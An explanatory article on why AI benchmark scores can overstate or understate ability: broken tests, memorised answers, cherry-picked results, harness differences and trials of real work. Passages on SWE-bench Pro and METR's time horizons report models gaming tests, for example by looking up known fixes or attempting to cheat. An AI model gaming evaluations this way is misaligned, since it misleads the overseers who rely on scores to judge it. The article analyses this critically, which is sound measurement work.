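Uneven progress seems to favour the first possibility, but it supports the law less than it appears to. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tested models of the time on ten kinds of mental ability taken from research on human intelligence. The models did well where knowledge mattered and had severe weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. Karpathy contrasts models' ability to reorganise a program of 100,000 lines with the same models' advice about the car wash. But models owe much of their knowledge to the text they were trained on before any reinforcement learning. Memory also lagged because the models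 had no good mechanism for it, even though it is easy to check by asking a model about something it learned the week before.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. However, some pairs have only five models in common, and the models often come from different years. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so the scores would correlate even if developers had improved each ability separately.

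Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for models' benchmark scores. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. The other is that there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In a statistical analysis, one general factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor mostly separated Anthropic's models from the rest. Anthropic's models were unusually good at acting as agents and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's known priorities and slightly favours the second explanation. The number of factors seems to depend on the method, since the *ADELE technical blog* cites one earlier study that found three and another that found only one.

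Tasks that developers probably didn't train on provide better evidence that gains spread to other tasks. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models had improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. The models also did nearly as well at writing large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a program can check the answers to all of these tasks, and to most of the benchmarks in the correlations, so these results don't show whether models have also improved at work that is hard to check.

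Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this directly. They trained copies of one small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward was either an exact check of the final answer or a score from a reward model, a second network that had learned from people's preferences between responses. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

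| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics problems, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with exact checks raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also greatly improved the conversation scores, which measure how often another language model preferred the response to one from a fixed competitor. However, the gain on AlpacaEval was only about half that from training on chat requests. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 and didn't close that gap.

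More surprisingly, chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it used no answer keys. Taken alone, this contradicts the idea that AI can improve quickly only at tasks whose answers can be checked. But a short course of either kind of training may bring out abilities that the model had already acquired from text. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of the gain in mathematics, which fits this explanation. Training with exact checks did better on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, scoring 14.3 per cent against 11.7 for chat training. The difference may be bigger for companies that train far larger models for much longer.

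The size of the gap in conversation also depends on which model judges the replies. When Yin and colleagues switched the judge to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training's lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13, though the order stayed the same. They tested only small models giving single replies, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

### Rewards from written criteria and model judges

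Karpathy thinks that almost everything can become checkable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of language models could judge writing. Developers have gone furthest with rubrics, lists of written criteria like those that examiners use to mark essays. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight w and let a language model decide whether a response meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward is

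Σ wc / Σ w.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The criteria might be telling them to call an ambulance (weight 1.0), asking about other symptoms (0.7), explaining possible causes (0.3) and not advising them to wait (0.9). A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. If the only criterion is that the answer must match the key, the formula becomes an ordinary exact check.

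Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used OpenAI's models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained a small model on the questions, with a judge model marking its answers. In the most successful version, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights of the criteria an answer met. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher than one whose judge had no criteria. A similar experiment in science produced a gain of 7 per cent on a multiple-choice test.

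In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on a judge's unaided marks scored 23.9 per cent. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 per cent, and turning the reference answer into marking criteria raised it to 35.9 per cent. When a language model wrote the criteria without seeing a reference answer, the score was 32.0 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the knowledge in the reference answers, which somebody has to supply for each new field. GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both the training and the main tests, so part of the gain on HealthBench may reflect what that model tends to score highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but less open to this objection.

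Developers now combine several kinds of reward. The system in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for many mathematical and scientific answers, runs programs against tests, and uses reward models where a good answer can take many forms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. AI judges remain less precise than tests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that they often give the same mark to responses of different quality, and methods like GRPO learn nothing from a group of responses that all get the same mark. The paper reports that judges become more accurate with a finer scale, repeated marking and separate criteria, all of which require more design work or computation.

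Rubrics let companies apply this training to medicine, law and other fields where good work is valuable but there is no answer key. They make medical advice faster to score, but the criteria reflect what doctors already believe about good advice. Finding out whether patients who follow the advice recover more often still takes as long as before.

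## How a benchmark stops measuring the ability it was built for

Every benchmark leaves some gap between the score and what people care about, and that gap can change as models improve and developers compete. Some faults in a benchmark make AI progress look faster than it is, while others hide real progress or make the scores less precise.

### Broad names for narrow tasks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares AI's best-known benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is the Carrot Room), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

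DARPA's shared tests had measured how well systems did specific jobs, such as transcribing speech. Researchers later treated scores on ImageNet and on GLUE (a collection of English-language tasks) as progress towards understanding images or language in general. Raji and colleagues objected that designers had put such tests together from whatever material was convenient, without a theory of the ability the tests were supposed to represent. They didn't deny that the tests were useful, and they accepted that GLUE might measure something well defined, namely whether what a model learns from one language task helps it with another.

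Later benchmarks have the same weakness. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78 per cent defined the ability they were meant to measure, but experts disagree about nearly half of those definitions. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. In 12 per cent, the designers chose all their questions from data that was easy to get, and in another 27 per cent they chose some that way. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately.

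*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure different abilities. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks from the same group did.

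Model rankings often depended more on how a benchmark was scored than on the ability it was named for. In one analysis, a shared format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by a language model) predicted similar rankings between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared named ability did.

BBQ is called a benchmark for social bias, but its scores may also depend on how well a model reasons. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a commercial model, so an improvement in reasoning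 could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

The gains may still be real, since a general ability may lie behind many of the scores, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove its effect. Some benchmarks also measured something distinct, as their names suggest. For example, a benchmark for excessive caution, which counts how often models refuse harmless requests, clearly measured something other than reasoning or knowledge. But a developer that reports gains on ten benchmarks may have far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, so the benchmarks' names tend to make progress look broader than it is.

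### Tests that reject correct answers

Errors in the questions can have the opposite effect. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, but early human checks suggested that about one in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42 per cent of the original 350.

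Epoch AI reported in June that scores rose for all models after the correction, while rankings stayed similar. The old version had evidently been marking right answers as wrong.

It's less clear how much the corrections affected scores. Digital Applied compares a score of 35.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the original Tier 4 with 72.5 per cent on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. But the two scores come from different sources, and corrections alone can't account for the whole increase. The original tier had 50 problems, of which GPT-5.5 solved about 18. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even on the extreme assumption that GPT-5.5 gained all 12 corrected problems and lost none through the removals, it would have 30 out of 43, or 70 per cent, so chance or different test settings probably contributed too.

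The errors could account for only part of the longer-term rise in scores. The best system at Tier 4's launch had solved only two or three problems. Even if it were credited with all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved only about a third of the new set, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score reflects a large improvement.

Programming benchmarks have a similar problem because automatic tests can be too strict. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from real changes to open-source Python programs. A model reads a description of a fault and edits the program, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

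OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular solution. In one task the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. Other tests checked for more than the description asked for. One description covered a single problem, but the tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

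The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. Models could already solve most of the others. The 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the 500, so if no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, not much above the existing record.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Nobody reviewed the tasks the filter had passed, so more may be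 broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

Some tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete solutions. The agents found this in 4.1 per cent of tasks, and it was the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4 per cent of tasks. A model that failed every task that was broken in other ways could score at most 75 to 77 per cent. The best score was 80.3 per cent, so at least one model must have passed some tasks that a good programmer, working only from the description, might well fail. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answer.

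### Answers the models had already seen

The original fixes for SWE-bench tasks are available online to anyone, including companies that collect text to train models. To test whether models had seen the tasks or fixes in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite both the fix and the details when given only a task's identification number.

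A model can pass an unfair test by using what it remembers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the program had introduced that setting.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability. Its audit doesn't fully establish this, because models that can recite some of the answers might have solved those tasks anyway, and OpenAI didn't measure how much contamination raised the scores.

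A test of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes programming tools and its own models, comes closer to estimating how much copying raises scores. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts, either online or in the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Looked-up answers had accounted for about 55 points, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Counting copied answers would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of copying on the score. Even so, 14 points is more than the gap between many competing models. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI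 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Unfair tests and leaked answers partly cancel out. Let f be the share of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, p the model's success rate on the fair tasks, and k its success rate on the unfair ones, which it can pass only by knowing or guessing what the tests expect. Its score is

(1 − f) × p + f × k.

Suppose that f, the share of unfair tasks, is 20 per cent, and that an old model solves 50 per cent of the fair tasks while a new one solves 75 per cent. If neither passes any unfair tasks, the score rises from 40 to 60 per cent, which understates the 25-point improvement. If the new model has memorised the answers to half of the unfair tasks, it scores 70 per cent, which overstates the improvement. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether they understate or overstate it.

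Keeping the questions private reduces contamination but makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the errors in the rest went largely unnoticed for more than a year. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, although Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI withholds 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI.

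*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating benchmarks more like university entrance exams. Questions would stay secret while in use, the organisers would replace a fixed share of them every round, and researchers could inspect the retired ones. Their checks would expose errors, but only after those errors had affected some results. The scheme would also be expensive, because experts would have to keep writing good questions.

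Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 such problems, and a program called Lean can check proposed proofs. There may still be mistakes in how the problems were written for Lean, especially since AI translated 18 of them, but the program can reliably check whether a proof is valid for the problem as written.

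### Choosing which results to publish

Even a sound test can give a misleading score if a developer runs it many times and publishes only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested several versions of a model there before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4.

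Luck alone can give such a company an advantage. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving its model.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that other developers could test as many versions as they liked, and that a company couldn't report its best test result because the leaderboard showed only the model it released. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulations treated the versions as equally good. If one really is better, choosing it is ordinary product development. New votes after the release also reduce the effect of luck.

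But new votes don't help if a company has tuned its model to please the voters. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, and LMArena tightened its rules. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's voting data, which gave them more material for this kind of tuning than smaller developers had.

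Benchmark writers can also bias a benchmark through their choice of questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models got wrong. Suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, but not the same half. If someone removes every question the first model can answer, it scores zero, while the second may still score well. In the same way, a new model can appear much better than the five old ones even if it is no better.

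### The software and the instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The best models scored below 1 per cent when it launched in March 2026. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

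Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The resulting score may understate what a customer can do with Astra and the software OpenAI designed for it. The higher score better reflects the complete product, but comparing it with another company's result on the standard harness would exaggerate Astra's lead. A forecaster who switched harnesses halfway through a series of scores would mistake the change of software for a sudden improvement in the model.

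Scores can also depend on how a model is prompted. Desai and colleagues gave models a question with no worked examples, whereas HELM, an earlier benchmark project, gave a few examples first. On four benchmarks that required models to write their own answer in an exact form, the two projects' rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. The projects had just three models in common, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that some models knew the answer and wrote it in the wrong form, so their scores understated their ability.

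### How to count cheating and average the results

A tester also has to decide how to score a model that gets the right result by breaking the rules. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting attempts at cheating, and warned that the figures weren't robust.

The way testers count cheating affects the success rate they report. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent (50 out of 80) if the cheating attempts are left out. Counting cheating as success overstates ability, while counting it as failure probably understates it, because the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Cursor took a better approach by closing the loophole and running the test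 again.

Averages involve similar choices. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) describes how the computer engineer John Mashey examined results on SuperGLUE, a harder, eight-task successor to GLUE. The leading model, ERNIE 3.0, had a higher average than humans, but humans were better at four of the tasks. When Mashey left out one task with an unusual result, humans had the higher average, so the claim that a machine had overtaken people at understanding language depended on that task.

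When a benchmark has few questions, chance makes close comparisons unreliable. Digital Applied quotes scores on the new FrontierMath Tier 4 of 78.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro and 75.6 for a Google system, each with a margin of error of more than 6 points. The 2.4-point difference could easily be noise. Unlike leaked answers, this error doesn't consistently favour newer models, so it matters much less for measuring a trend over several years than for judging which model is ahead this month.

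### Training aimed at the tests

Computer makers faced the same temptation in the 1980s, when customers compared machines using a small program called Dhrystone. Mashey recalled that marketing staff asked engineers to add an instruction to a chip just to run Dhrystone faster. The instruction would have done little for the programs customers used.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that researchers want good results when they release a model, so they look to the evaluations for ideas about what to train it on. He thought this might help explain why models do well on hard tests yet make basic mistakes, such as fixing one bug by creating another and then bringing back the first. The explanation is plausible and doesn't require leaked answers or dishonesty, but he offered it only as a possibility and didn't measure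 the effect.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer open models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. They then gave all the models the same practice material for each benchmark and tested them again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that it came mainly from more practice at that kind of question.

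This overstates progress if people read the scores as evidence of better general methods. But practice can teach a useful skill, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics also improved programming. Giving every model the same practice also makes the comparison fairer. The study covered open models from 2024 and earlier, so it can't show how much later progress came from RL environments modelled on tests.

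Evidence from human competitors suggests chasing a score needn't crowd out new ideas. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, examined nearly 1,500 programs from machine learning contests on the website Kaggle. Stronger and weaker contestants did about the same amount of routine work, such as trying many settings, but the stronger ones used considerably more creative techniques. In the economists' theoretical model, competition leads the weaker contestants to do too much routine work, and larger rewards for the top places encourage everyone to be more creative. AI companies have far more money and computing power than Kaggle contestants, so they may behave differently.

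The computer industry eventually replaced Dhrystone with a better benchmark. Engineers from competing companies, tired of tests that encouraged such tricks, founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its benchmark measures how quickly a computer runs a collection of real programs, and SPEC keeps changing the collection. The scores compare each machine with a computer from 1978, and they have risen by a factor of 50,000 over 40 years. Church and Alonso attribute SPEC's influence to its practical use, since it helped people decide which computer to buy.

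A benchmark can therefore stay useful for decades in a competitive industry if its tasks come from real use and its organisers keep replacing them. This was easier for SPEC than it is for organisers of AI benchmarks, because a program's speed can be measured directly. A similar benchmark for language models would require someone to judge the quality of work that may have no single right answer.

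## Benchmark scores compared with performance at real work

Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks from paid work. Other researchers have asked professionals to review AI output, or measured what people achieve when they use AI. These studies measure usefulness more directly than AI companies' revenue does.

### Benchmarks made from paid work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations that people mostly do on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and either pick the better one or call it a tie. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals when GDPval launched,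 and the win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from about 10 to 35 per cent in a year.

A month later, Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI). It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork, including a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

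*APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The AI has to find what it needs in folders that also contain duplicates and files from unrelated projects. A language model then marks the answer against a list of facts.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed all three for Epoch AI in February 2026:

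| Benchmark | Average time a person needs | Best score in February 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% (including 14% ties) | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Models of the same generation scored anywhere from 4 to 74 per cent on work that people pay for. Task length can't be the only reason, because the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest. APEX-Agents' designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models, whereas GDPval's designers supplied only the information each task required. RLI projects mostly call for images, video or 3D models, which AI handled much worse than text at the time.

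Brand and Burnham expected scores on these benchmarks to rise along with the practical value of AI, but they judged the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole job. The AI receives one set of instructions and produces one result, without having to find out what a client really wants, respond to comments or follow a company's policies. They thought even AI with near-perfect scores would mainly change how people work, so that they spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

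Scores on the RLI have since risen quickly. The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects at launch and 4 per cent in February. By July Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reproduces the ranking of 10 November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 per cent, nearly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. The Center for AI Safety calculates that the best score doubles every three months, which can happen only once more because the maximum is 100 per cent.

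Part of the increase came from better harnesses. In the first tests, the models had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. They now have up to 24 hours. But even with much more time and software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent, so better models probably account for most of the rise since then.

The systems do best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data. They have most trouble with projects in which many files have to be consistent, such as drawings and 3D models of the same house. Programming projects also often go wrong, even though AI companies devote so much training to programming. A freelance client judges how the finished program looks and behaves, and automatic tests check little of that.

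Models score much lower on GDPx, a newer benchmark with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose these fields because they expect the best models to be most valuable there (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). One finance task requires the model to find the relevant facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12 per cent when GDPx came out on 2 November, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters blocked part of the work in biology and cybersecurity, so some of the scores understate what the models can do.

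OpenAI now uses a second version of GDPval with longer workflows from real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't check the result.

### Experts who reviewed finished work

Programming allows the cleanest comparison, because the same code can go through automatic tests and then to a person who decides whether to use it. METR made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into three of the open-source programs in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents using models from mid-2024 to late 2025.

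The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automatic tests.

The maintainers' approval rate also seemed to grow about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR considers this finding shaky. The experiment may exaggerate the gap, because human contributors can revise a rejected change after reading the maintainer's comments and the agents could not.

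Research is harder to judge than a bug fix. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. Still, Owen (2026) also concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a different evaluation.

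Epoch AI's latest test of models on its employees' real tasks, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026), compared six models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI could do Epoch's work. The test probably follows the design of one from October, which used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Reviewers marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have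 rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The code worked, but GPT-6 Astra missed a mistake that a competent researcher would have noticed.

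A model that meets most of the criteria may still complete almost no tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of work has ten criteria, a person will use it only if it meets all of them, and a model has the same independent chance p of meeting each one. The chance that the work is usable is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance that the work is usable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
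| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If the criteria were independent, a rise from 65 to 80 per cent would look like great progress on a chart but make little difference to an employer, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent would make a large difference. But the criteria aren't independent, and models tend to meet the easy ones first. Hong and colleagues suspect this happened in their test, so the last third of the criteria may take longer to meet than the first two-thirds did.

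Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task was sensible, but if they keep dropping tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the job AI can take over.

### Trials and field data

AI worked alone in all the tests above, but in most jobs a person uses it, and that person's skill and patience affect the result. METR's first trial of people working with AI is still the best known of its kind, although the AI it tested is now old. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or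 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by itself, so anyone relying on the benchmark would have expected AI to help. The trial also casts doubt on surveys in which employees estimate how much time AI saves them.

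The sample was small, and these programmers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain than a newcomer. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understates the benefit. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

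Saving time on a task matters little to customers unless it leads to more or better products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this further effect. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), and downloads showed no corresponding increase. Activity is a loose measure, since a programmer can make many small changes of little value. But the figures also fit a simple bottleneck. If coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed to bring out a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the number of releases rises by a factor of

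1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

If coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed to produce a release, AI that made coding instantaneous would raise the number of releases by only 56 per cent until people also sped up design, testing and approval. The 36 per cent is calculated to match the published figures, so this result shows only that those figures are compatible with a bottleneck.

Laboratory work depends on physical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard virology techniques over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use language models. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a written test about practical laboratory problems.

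Only 5.2 per cent of the people with language models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model group did better at four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but not a moderate one, and newer models may help more.

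### Why scores and usefulness differ

Weak tests explain part of the gap. The comparison by METR's maintainers isolates this part best, because the test results and the maintainers' decisions concern the same code. A slow-moving company or an unskilled user can't be the reason a maintainer rejects a change that passes the tests. If the 24-point difference holds for other kinds of work, a score of 80 per cent on an automatic test would mean that somewhat more than half of the work was acceptable. The difference is probably larger for jobs that are harder to test than programming.

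Other failures show that models lack skills the work requires. Scale AI examined hundreds of rejected submissions from the first round of the RLI and found that 45.6 per cent were below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that stopped too early. The GDPx results suggest that models also have trouble finding the relevant facts in large collections of files, and Epoch's staff found them weakest at open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that average success rates in an MIT study were lower for skilled legal and IT work than for the written tasks in construction and maintenance jobs.

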